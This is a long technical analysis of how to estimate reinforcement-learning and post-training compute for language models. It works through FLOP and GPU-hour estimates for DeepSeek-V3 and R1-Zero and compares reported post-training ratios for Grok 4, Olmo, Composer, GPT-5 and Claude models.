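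Long rollouts increase the compute needed for attention, which kNT leaves out, as 6ND does. In a standard transformer, attention adds about the same percentage to every pass, so k stays the same while the compute per token rises. For a model 4,096 wide, the comparisons between tokens add about 17% at a sequence length of 8,192 and 67% at 32,768. If pretraining used the shorter length and the rollouts the longer one, the RL ratio would be about 1.4 times what the token formula gives. In designs such as DeepSeek-V3's, where attention takes more operations in generation than in training, k also rises with length.

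### Agents that read tool output

An agent's rollout contains text that the model did not write, such as search results or messages from a user. The trip-planning agents of Zhu and colleagues could take up to 30 steps, and a single tool response could be 8,192 tokens long. The model processes this text during the rollout, at 2N operations per token, and again during the update. The update does not train the model to produce the tool output, but the model still needs that output as context for its own tokens. T should therefore include tool output as well as the tokens the model wrote.

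The compute needed for generation depends on how often the model reads the same text. If the software stores intermediate results between turns, the model processes each token once and 8N remains a fair estimate. If the model instead rereads the whole conversation at every turn, and each of the m turns adds the same number of tokens, it processes (m + 1)/2 times as many tokens as the finished text contains. For 30 turns, this is 15.5 times, so generation takes 31N per token of finished text, compared with 6N for the update.

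### Why generation took 89% of the compute in one study

In a run with k = 8, generation accounts for a quarter of the compute. Gill and colleagues found a very different split when they trained Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks for a retailer. Their run had 50 batches of 20 tasks, with 16 attempts per task.

| Part of the run | Tokens | FLOP per token | Compute (FLOP) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
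| Generation, including text the model read | 2.49 billion | 2N | 4.1 × 10^19 | 89% |
| Update | 0.108 billion | 6N | 0.5 × 10^19 | 11% |

An update takes three times as much compute per token as generation, but generation processed 23 times as many tokens. Part of this gap in tokens arose because the software dropped every group whose attempts all received the same score, leaving between 8 and 20 of the 20 groups in each batch. Even if only 8 had remained every time, this would explain only a factor of 2.5.

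The remaining factor of nine probably comes from the model rereading the conversation at each turn. Across the run's 16,000 rollouts, the model processed an average of about 156,000 tokens per rollout during generation. The rollouts used in the update averaged only about 7,000 to 17,000 tokens each, depending on how many groups the software dropped. Gill and colleagues state that their generation count includes both the text the model reads before each reply and the text it writes. If turns were equally long, a conversation of about 17 turns would be enough to produce the factor of nine.

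The 89% figure may therefore overstate the arithmetic the chips performed. If the software reused stored results between turns, the chips did less work than the token count implies. Counting each token of a conversation only once would limit the gap to a factor of about 2.5 and generation's share to about 45%.

Gill and colleagues trained with LoRA, which has the opposite effect. LoRA freezes the model's original parameters and adjusts a small set of added ones, so the backward pass does not need to calculate how the frozen parameters should change. An update would then take about 4N operations per token instead of 6N, and generation's share would rise to about 92%.

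The split determines how much compute a developer can save by generating fewer tokens. Gill and colleagues used their scoring model to stop rollouts early once it predicted the outcome with high confidence. In one configuration, this halved the number of generated tokens to 1.25 billion and reduced the run's estimated compute by 47%. The agent succeeded on 31.9% of new tasks, compared with 35.0% for the ordinary run. In a run with k = 8, halving generation alone would save only 12.5%.

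## Operations and GPU-hours: DeepSeek-V3 and R1 worked through

Counting the operations in an RL run requires the number and length of the rollouts, which developers rarely publish. Some publish the time their chips spent on the run instead, and an outsider can estimate training compute from that:

C = number of chips × time in seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, a 2020 image model from OpenAI that took about 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100. The V100 has a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation:

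2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Utilisation is usually the least certain input. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30–50%, so a guess of 40% would be at most a third too high. That range describes pretraining and is badly wrong for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek has published enough about DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero to test both methods on pretraining and reinforcement learning.

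### DeepSeek-V3 from both directions

The operation count for V3's pretraining is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the chip time at 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 180,000 for each trillion tokens. The chips were 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips to comply with export rules. Dividing one figure by the other gives the speed at which each chip did useful work:

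3.3 × 10^24 FLOP / (2.664 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds) = 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s

Utilisation is this speed divided by the chip's peak speed, which for the H800 depends on the version and the number format. Nvidia sells the H800 as a plug-in card (PCIe) and as a faster module (SXM). Each runs about twice as fast in an 8-bit format (FP8) as in the usual 16-bit one (BF16). In January 2025, Epoch AI assumed the PCIe card and FP8, which gave a utilisation of 23%.

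| H800 version | Number format | Peak (FLOP/s) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 8-bit | 1.5 × 10^15 | 23% |
| PCIe | 16-bit | 0.75 × 10^15 | 46% |
| SXM | 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 17% |
| SXM | 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 | 35% |

All four percentages describe the same run at the same speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) later settled the chip version by describing the company's H800s as SXM modules. There is no single number format, because V3's training used 8-bit arithmetic for the forward pass and both gradient calculations in most of its matrices but kept attention and the output table in higher precision. Dividing the weight operations by the 8-bit peak and the attention operations by the 16-bit peak gives the shortest time the chips could have taken. The actual run took about 4.6 times as long, a utilisation of 22%.

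DeepSeek's own utilization figures are higher, at 38.9% or 43.7%, because Zhao and colleagues use the 16-bit peak and include attention. They count 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion from 6N, which gives 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The higher percentage also includes attention between token pairs that the model masks. At their measured throughput of 272.8 billion tokens a day, training on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, which matches the technical report almost exactly.

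Someone estimating compute from GPU-hours alone would need to pair the utilisation with the right peak. At 30–50% of the 16-bit SXM peak, 2.664 million GPU-hours gives 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which contains the operation count. Applying the same percentages to the 8-bit peak gives 5.7 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.7 to 2.9 times the operation count. The 30–50% range comes largely from 16-bit training, and it is too high for 8-bit training because chips that compute twice as fast spend more of their time waiting for data.

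Much of that waiting is for other chips. V3's experts are on different chips, and every token must go to eight experts in nearly every layer. Epoch AI calculated that delivering the tokens to the experts in the forward pass alone would have taken over 11 days if all the traffic had used the network between machines. With the return trips and the backward pass, communication could have taken longer than the whole run. DeepSeek avoided this by sending each token to at most four machines and computing on one batch while another was in transit. Even so, the chips were idle for about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step.

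### How wide the error bands are

Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident" (within a factor of 3), "likely" (within a factor of 10) or "speculative" (within a factor of 31). It treats each range as a 90% confidence interval, so about one estimate in ten should fall outside its range.

An estimate counts as confident if utilisation is the only input that has to be guessed. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it for a week on one V100 but did not say which number format they used. The format could change the result by a factor of 4, so the estimate is rated one level lower. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because its inputs come from second-hand reports. Each label reflects the most uncertain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so a "speculative" entry can still contain a good compute figure.

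For V3, choosing the wrong row of the table above would cause an error of at most a factor of 2.6, which is inside the narrowest band. Some commentators doubted DeepSeek's figures because V3 outperformed Llama 3 70B, which used about twice the training compute. Epoch AI attributes this to V3's better architecture and considers the reported GPU-hours, if anything, high for a model of this design. The two methods are not fully independent here, since DeepSeek supplied both the token count and the GPU-hours. But if DeepSeek had understated the GPU-hours severalfold, the reported utilisation would have been implausibly high, and it is ordinary.

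When Epoch AI has little other information, it uses a third method, which infers compute from benchmark scores. With Llama 3 as the reference, this method would have greatly overestimated V3's training compute.

### R1-Zero before the disclosure

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and R1-Zero, a related experimental model. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to the V3 base model, without supervised fine-tuning, and used fixed rules to score its answers to questions in mathematics, programming and logic. The first version of the R1 paper did not give the batch size or the GPU-hours, so Epoch AI estimated the compute from the information available.

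The estimate used about 8,000 training steps and an average answer length of about 4,000 tokens, both read from the paper's charts. It used the batch settings of an earlier DeepSeek project, which had 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. This gives about 2.1 trillion generated tokens. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, the estimated total was 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 19% of V3's pretraining compute.

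The 8 in this estimate is 4 for generation plus 4 for the backward pass, instead of the usual 2 for generation plus 6 for the update. Epoch AI allowed 4 for generation because V3's attention takes about as much compute as its parameters at this length. It left out the update's forward pass and the reference model. These choices matter much less than the batch size. Epoch AI named that as the biggest source of uncertainty and suggested that the result might be too high by a factor of 2.

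The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* on September 17, about eight months later, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The supplement to that paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, lists the chip time as 512 H800s for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. The January estimate would have required 170% of that peak, or 85% of the 8-bit peak, so it cannot be right.

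### Recalculating from the published settings

The latest version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also gives the batch. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. (The supplement lists the same batch for a 32-billion-parameter version.)

10,400 steps × 32 questions × 16 answers = 5.3 million answers

Epoch AI had assumed 524 million answers, about 100 times as many.

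A "step" in the paper is one update, made from a batch of 512 answers. The paper also says that each rollout generates 8,192 outputs, which DeepSeek split into 16 such batches. Using 8,192 as the number of answers per step would multiply the compute estimate by 16. At 8,000 tokens per answer, it would also require the chips to run at about 70% of their peak, far above anything they reached in pretraining.

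The text still doesn't give the average answer length, although a chart shows it. Epoch AI read the original chart as showing about 4,000 tokens over the first 8,000 steps, rising to about 8,000 at the end. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the answers became markedly longer. If the last 2,200 steps averaged 12,000 tokens per answer, the mean for the whole run would be about 5,700. The table uses a central value of 6,000 and a plausible range of 4,000 to 10,000.

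The run used a reference model, so the table counts 10 FLOP per active parameter per token. Recomputing the old probabilities would raise this by a fifth. The figures that include attention use the earlier values for V3's design and assume that, on average, half an answer's length comes before each token. Utilisation is relative to the 16-bit SXM peak.

| Mean answer length | Rollout tokens | Compute, parameters only (FLOP) | Compute with attention (FLOP) | RL ratio | Utilisation |
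|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 21 billion | 0.8 × 10^22 | 0.9 × 10^22 | 0.24–0.26% | 2.2–2.6% |
| 6,000 | 32 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 0.36–0.42% | 3.3–4.3% |
| 10,000 | 53 billion | 2.0 × 10^22 | 3.0 × 10^22 | 0.60–0.80% | 5.5–8.2% |

For both RL and pretraining, the first number in each range counts only the compute from parameters, and the second also includes attention. Assuming that every answer ran to its maximum length would give 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP from the parameters alone, four to ten times the figures in the table.

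The January estimate was therefore too high by a factor of 20 to 80, which probably puts it outside even the "speculative" band. Epoch AI also guessed that all the training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $1 million, while DeepSeek's figure, at the same $2 per GPU-hour, is $294,000. This dollar estimate was closer because two errors partly cancelled. Epoch AI assumed far too many answers, but it also assumed that the chips would run as efficiently as in pretraining. It had considered a utilisation of about 5% and dismissed it as unrealistic. Relative to the peak throughput that Epoch AI used, R1-Zero's utilisation was probably between 1% and 5%.

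### What the 3.75% figure measures

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, write that R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, "3.75% of its pre-training compute". This is a ratio of chip time, 100,000 / 2,664,000. In operations, the ratio is about a tenth of that. The two are related by

RL ratio in FLOP = RL ratio in GPU-hours × (utilisation in RL / utilisation in pretraining)

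For the central case, counting parameters only, 3.8% × 3.3 / 34.6 gives 0.36%.

R1 needs a separate calculation because DeepSeek trained it from the V3 base model rather than from R1-Zero. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand conversational examples of reasoning and applied RL. It then fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples and ran a second RL stage of 1,700 steps. The supplement lists 41,000 GPU-hours for R1 and 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data, together 1.7% of V3's pretraining time. Adding R1-Zero raises this to 5.5%. It arguably belongs in the total because, according to Epoch AI, cleaned-up R1-Zero answers went into R1's first fine-tuning set. These figures exclude DeepSeek's preliminary experiments, which used a smaller model and older chips.

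R1's supervised fine-tuning appears much larger relative to R1-Zero's RL when measured in operations than in GPU-hours. Epoch AI assumed about 8,000 tokens per sample, which gives 12.8 billion tokens over two passes and 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP. That is about a quarter of R1-Zero's RL compute on the parameters-only count. At V3's pretraining speed, the fine-tuning would take about 2,300 GPU-hours, or 2% of R1-Zero's total.

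### Why generation occupies chips for so long

Generation accounts for a fifth of the operations in a run like R1-Zero's and a quarter in a run without a reference model, but it takes up most of the running time. Six papers on training software measured this share: *SRT* (2026), *EfficientRollout* (2026), *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026), *ROSE* (2026), *BatchGen* (2026) and *TAILROLL* (2026).

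| Paper | What it measured | Generation's share of training time |
|---|---|---|
| *SRT* | Average over four RL algorithms | 65% |
| *EfficientRollout* | Qwen2.5-7B, first 20 steps | 58–71% |
| *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* | Several maximum answer lengths | 64–82% |
| *ROSE* | Agents that act over several turns | Over 70% |
| *BatchGen* | RL in general | 60–80% |
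| *TAILROLL* | Several workloads | 50–76% |

All six papers propose ways to speed up generation, so they may favour workloads where it is slow, but their agreement is still striking. If generation takes 65% of the time and a quarter of the operations, and updates account for the rest of both, the chips perform operations more than five times as fast during updates as during generation. If utilisation were 35% during updates, it would average 16% over the whole run.

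Generation is slow partly because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. In a 16-bit format, each weight takes two bytes. A chip writing a single answer uses each weight it reads for one multiplication and one addition, so it performs one operation per byte. An H800 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second and could perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so writing a single answer uses about a third of 1% of its peak computing speed. In pretraining, the chip applies each weight it reads to thousands of tokens.

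Generating many answers at once is more efficient because each reading of the weights serves all of them. Mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches because each expert processes only some of the tokens. If one copy of V3 generated all 8,192 answers of an R1-Zero rollout together, each expert would process about 256 tokens at a time. Once only 100 answers were unfinished, it would process about three. An operator only generating text in bulk can add more requests, but *BatchGen* points out that RL fixes the batch size, typically at 256 to 1,024 answers.

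A larger batch helps less with attention, because each answer has its own stored results from earlier tokens, and the chip has to read them again for every new token. According to Zhao and colleagues, these results take 516 kilobytes per earlier token in Llama 3.1 405B, or about 5 gigabytes for an answer of 10,000 tokens. V3's compressed attention needs only 70 kilobytes per token. It requires extra arithmetic, which is why Epoch AI describes V3 as unusual in that arithmetic limits its speed on long texts more than memory does.

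The other large cause is waiting for the longest answers. In the Qwen2.5-7B run that *EfficientRollout* measured, half the answers were finished within 13 seconds and 99% within 30, but the rollout lasted 88 seconds. For nearly two-thirds of that time, the chips were working on the last 1%. *BatchGen* reports that on 16 chips, eight or fewer answers, each over 40,000 tokens long, were still unfinished for 30–80% of the rollout time. *TAILROLL* found that the generating software was idle for 17–57% of the rollout.

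R1-Zero's settings suggest that it had this problem too. Its 10,400 updates took 198 hours and required 650 rounds of generation, so each round and its 16 updates took about 18 minutes on average. DeepSeek's public service generated about 50 tokens per second for each user in early 2025. At that speed, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22. If every round contained one answer of the maximum length, those answers would take 143 of the 198 hours. The real figure may be lower, since DeepSeek used a technique that drafts tokens ahead to generate the longest answers faster. Updating the model on 32 billion tokens at V3's pretraining speed would have taken about 5,800 GPU-hours, or 6% of the run's total.

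The updates were probably slower than that. Each R1-Zero update covered about 3 million tokens, compared with 63 million in a V3 pretraining step on four times as many chips, so each chip processed about a fifth as many tokens between synchronisations. Moving models out of the chips' memory and loading others between phases also took time.

Chips can also sit idle while waiting for the environment. Running a model's code against tests takes time but needs no accelerator. DeepSeek's software hid some of this delay by doing other work during the tests, but it could not hide all such delays. *DeepSeek-R1* gives slow evaluation as the reason DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering. *ROSE* found that at least three-quarters of agent rollouts finished within the first 30% of the rollout time, leaving many chips idle while the slowest rollouts continued.

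### The choice of unit

FLOP is the better unit for comparing runs on different hardware. Khatri and colleagues ran one experiment for 100,000 GPU-hours, almost exactly R1-Zero's figure. But they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on GB200 chips, which are a generation newer than the H800, so the similar hours are almost no guide to the relative amounts of computation. Researchers can also use FLOP to divide a fixed budget between training stages without tying the result to one cluster, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* does in its main analysis.

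GPU-hours count all the time that chips are assigned to a run, including time they spend idle. A chip waiting for the last answer in a batch performs no operations, but it costs as much as a busy one and cannot train anything else. Some improvements therefore reduce GPU-hours without reducing operations. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of running generation and training at the same time. Both reached about the same final performance, but the one with less idle time used fewer GPU-hours. Drafting tokens ahead can reduce GPU-hours while increasing operations. DeepSeek reports that it makes generation 1.8 times as fast, but the chips do extra work on drafts that the model rejects.

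GPU-hours are also easier to establish. DeepSeek's figure of 101,000 GPU-hours is a record of actual use, whereas the FLOP figure depends on an answer length read off a chart and on which passes are counted, and its plausible values differ by more than a factor of 3. Recorded hours can still be hard to interpret when the chips are not used only for training. *ROSE*, for example, generates rollouts on chips that also serve users, so someone has to decide how many of those hours to count as training.

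GPU-hours are therefore the natural unit for RL's share of a developer's budget, but comparing RL with an operation count such as 6ND requires FLOP. Converting between the two requires the utilisation of each stage, which outsiders know only roughly. In an analysis of spending on research and training, Epoch AI assumes 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for RL. Within those ranges, if RL used 10% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, it could have used anywhere from 1.4% to 13% as many FLOP. R1-Zero's estimated utilisation is mostly below the RL range, so these ranges may be too narrow.

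## How large post-training has been in released models

Published figures for the size of post-training range from 0.2% of pretraining to more than five times pretraining. Some of that spread reflects growth since 2024, and the rest comes from differences in what developers measure. Some count only RL, others add fine-tuning or further pretraining, and several don't say whether "compute" means operations, chip time or money.

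The table gives each figure as a percentage of pretraining where possible. xAI made Grok 4, the non-profit research institute Ai2 made Olmo, and Cursor, which sells a coding tool, made the Composer models.

| Date | Model | Size relative to pretraining | Unit | What the figure covers | Denominator | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3 with human feedback | 1.6% | FLOP | RL alone | GPT-3 pretraining | Developer |
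| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | GPU-hours | All post-training | V3 pretraining | Developer |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.8% | GPU-hours | RL alone | V3 pretraining | Developer |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.2–0.8% | FLOP | RL alone | V3 pretraining | Outside estimate from the developer's settings |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | GPU-hours | All post-training, without R1-Zero | V3 pretraining | Developer |
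| June 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | No ratio (258,000 GPU-hours) | GPU-hours | RL alone | None | Developer |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | About 100% | Not stated | RL alone | Pretraining | Developer |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | Cost | All post-training | Pretraining | Developer |
| December 2025 | Olmo 3.1, 32B | 8% | GPU-hours | An extension of one RL run | All earlier training | Calculated from the developer's figures |
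| Early 2026 | Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Not stated | All post-training | Pretraining of the base model | Developer, as reported |
| March 2026 | Composer 2 | About 300% | Not stated | Continued pretraining, fine-tuning and RL | Training of Kimi K2.5 | Cursor employee |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | About 570% | Not stated | Continued pretraining and RL | Training of Kimi K2.5 | Developer, as reported |

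### DeepSeek from V3 to V3.2

DeepSeek's report on V3 lists 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training. R1 and R1-Zero, which share V3's base model, took about 147,000 in total. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. DeepSeek considered this a lot for an open model and argued that open models do badly on hard tasks partly because their developers spend too little on post-training.

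If "cost" means chip time at a rental price, as in DeepSeek's earlier accounts, 10% of V3's pretraining is 266,000 GPU-hours, or about $530,000 at $2 per hour. That is 1.8 times the combined total for R1 and R1-Zero. Measured in operations, the ratio of post-training to pretraining is probably lower, because chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL.

The percentage also depends on which stages count as post-training. Before post-training, DeepSeek trained V3.2 on another 943.7 billion tokens to adapt it to sparse attention. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so this took about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6% of V3's original pretraining. DeepSeek calls this stage continued pretraining, but counting it as post-training would raise the percentage from 10% to roughly 16%.

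DeepSeek also trained several models during post-training for V3.2. It first used large-scale RL to train specialists in domains such as mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists then generated training data for the final model, which went through thousands more RL steps. Counting only the final RL run would omit the RL used to train the specialists.

### MiniMax-M1 and Olmo 3

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported in June 2025 that the full RL run for its reasoning model MiniMax-M1 took three weeks on 512 H800s, which would have cost $534,700 to rent. This is about 258,000 GPU-hours, two and a half times R1-Zero's total on the same type of chip and close to the minimum implied for V3.2. MiniMax did not report a pretraining total with these figures, so they don't give a ratio of RL to pretraining compute.

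According to Ai2, training its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or 1.4 million GPU-hours, including a first round of post-training. For Olmo 3.1, Ai2 continued the RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which added 113,000 GPU-hours, or 8% of the earlier total. The full ratio of RL to other training must be higher, because this calculation counts the first RL run as part of the other training.

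### Grok 4

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run RL at "pretraining scale" on its 200,000-GPU cluster, using more than ten times the compute of its earlier RL. A chart at the launch showed pretraining and RL as about equally large. xAI gave no FLOP or GPU-hour figures for either.

The missing unit makes a large difference. If the two stages took equal chip time, RL would have used 14% to 133% as many operations as pretraining, based on Epoch AI's utilisation ranges of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for RL. If Grok 4's pretraining took at least 10^26 FLOP, as Grok-3's training did, even the low end would be about a thousand times the RL compute of R1-Zero, an open model.

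### Composer and the Kimi base model

Cursor's figures are the highest in the table. Cursor scaled RL 20 times further for Composer 1.5 than for Composer 1 on the same pretrained model, according to Digital Applied, and Composer 1.5's post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining.

Composer 2 followed in March 2026. The same day, a user on X found that it was based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson, a developer at Cursor, confirmed this and wrote that "only ~1/4 of the compute" came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training, as quoted in techbird365's *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026). VentureBeat reports the same split. Cursor's training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base model's.

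The added compute includes more pretraining, so this is not an RL ratio. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on mostly code, including a long-context phase and then a short round of fine-tuning, followed by RL on coding tasks. A test on a smaller Qwen model gave Cursor a reason to use both stages. Cursor gave three versions of the model different amounts of continued pretraining and then identical RL runs, and the versions with lower prediction error earned higher rewards.

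Robinson did not say what he meant by compute. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and builds on Kimi K2, which Moonshot trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training on those tokens alone took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so if he meant FLOP, Cursor would have added at least 9 × 10^24. That equals 46 trillion more tokens of pretraining, or 35 trillion rollout tokens at 8 FLOP per parameter per token. R1-Zero's whole run had about 32 billion rollout tokens. Cursor may have done this much, but the comparison would be easier to believe if it were in chip time or money. Chip time would also be hard to compare, because Cursor trained in an 8-bit format on Nvidia's B300 chips, and an hour on one may not match an hour on whatever chips Moonshot used.

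Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, uses the same base. Creeta reports in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* that Cursor's launch graphic attributed about 85% of the total compute to Cursor's additional training and RL. That added compute is 5.7 times the compute of the base, compared with 3 times for Composer 2, so it nearly doubled in two months. The percentages behind both ratios are rounded, so the increase is uncertain by perhaps a third either way. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions continued pretraining as well as 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, so the 85% again covers more than RL.

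Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. Cursor will have to do the pretraining that Moonshot did for the Composer models, and that compute will count in the denominator of the post-training share.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI has traditionally used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT than for the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke this pattern and probably used less than GPT-4.5. According to the article, OpenAI focused instead on post-training a smaller model.

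Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the techniques behind reasoning models, tripling post-training compute could then improve performance at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, for a tiny fraction of the additional compute. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute by about a factor of 10 without losing performance. It calls this a rough estimate from limited data, and the factor varies with the benchmark.

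As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would achieve the same performance. The ratio of post-training to pretraining spending would rise from 1% to 10%, even though post-training spending hadn't changed. The dollar amounts are only loosely based on the real models. In a note to the same article, Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training cost at around $500 million and expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less.

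OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or post-trained the smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the data. Scaling up post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding.

How safe the conclusion is depends on the size of GPT-5's base model. Suppose its pretraining took a fraction s of GPT-4.5's, and its post-training ratio was r. Ignoring GPT-4.5's own small post-training stage, GPT-5 used less compute if

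s × (1 + r) < 1, or r < 1/s − 1

If GPT-5's pretraining used a tenth as much compute as GPT-4.5's, its post-training could have used up to nine times as much compute as its pretraining. If GPT-5's pretraining used half as much as GPT-4.5's, its post-training could have used at most the same amount as its pretraining.

This conclusion is in tension with an estimate Epoch AI itself cites, that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% in September 2024, that rate would bring post-training to more than five times pretraining by August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The conclusion would then hold only if GPT-5's pretraining took less than about 15% of GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI probably assumes slower growth, since it also says that post-training will "soon" be large enough for tripling it to be like tripling the whole budget.

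Epoch AI based its forecast about GPT-6 on that same growth. Once post-training makes up much of the total compute, a developer can no longer multiply it without greatly increasing the total, and Epoch AI thought post-training would reach that point within little more than a year. OpenAI was also about to bring many more chips online. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use much more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless training data or RL environments ran short.

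The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute, including experiments, than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### What has come out since

Later evidence supports the smaller base model. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, writes that OpenAI used the GPT-4o base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months its progress came from post-training alone. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the pretraining loss (the error in predicting text) of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives some of the values. GPT-4o and o1 are both at 0.904 and o3 is at 0.902, as one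 would expect if they share a base. GPT-4.5 is clearly lower, at 0.876. These losses don't show how much RL the later models received.

The GPT-6 forecast is harder to check. OpenAI released GPT-6 models in 2026 with far lower losses, including 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

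This fits a return to heavy pretraining, but better algorithms and data also reduce loss without extra compute. The test set also comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so a shift towards code in the training text could explain some of the fall in loss. OpenAI released losses but not FLOP, and the forecast about compute remains unconfirmed.

Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that many took far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that Anthropic has clarified that this upper limit includes RL.

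Those models therefore used less compute than Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. This counts against the idea that training compute for leading models in general would soon return to its old growth. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to algorithmic progress.

"Most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, and he takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a working figure for the first Fable 5. He estimates compute from hardware and from what Anthropic charges for running its models, guessing at profit margins and chip utilisation. Such figures are uncertain, and the statement from Anthropic led him to halve his estimate of the chips behind its Opus 4 models. The figures also cover only pretraining.

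No RL ratio has been published for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest released models from OpenAI and Anthropic. As of early December 2026, Google had not published a loss curve, and commentators were calling on it to do so, as OpenAI and Anthropic had.

### Shares of a whole company's compute

People sometimes quote estimates for entire companies as if they filled this gap. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute was allocated from early 2024 to late 2026. Pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%, while the share for post-training and RL rises from 5% to 55%. The ratio of post-training and RL to pretraining therefore rises from less than 0.1 to almost 8.

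Much of this compute never went into a released model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that final runs were a small share of that spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and the Chinese developer Z.ai, and the rest went to experiments and other research. Quarterly shares are also distorted when pretraining and RL happen at different times. A company that pretrains one base model and then applies RL to it for 18 months, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-4o, will use almost no compute for pretraining in most quarters, even if pretraining the base model took more compute than any single RL run.

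RL could make up a large share of training compute and still be compatible with Anthropic's limit of 10^26 FLOP. If a model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for RL, the pretraining would take 40 million GPU-hours on H100s at 35% utilisation, and the RL would take 140 million at 10% utilisation. RL would then account for half of the operations and more than three-quarters of the chip time.

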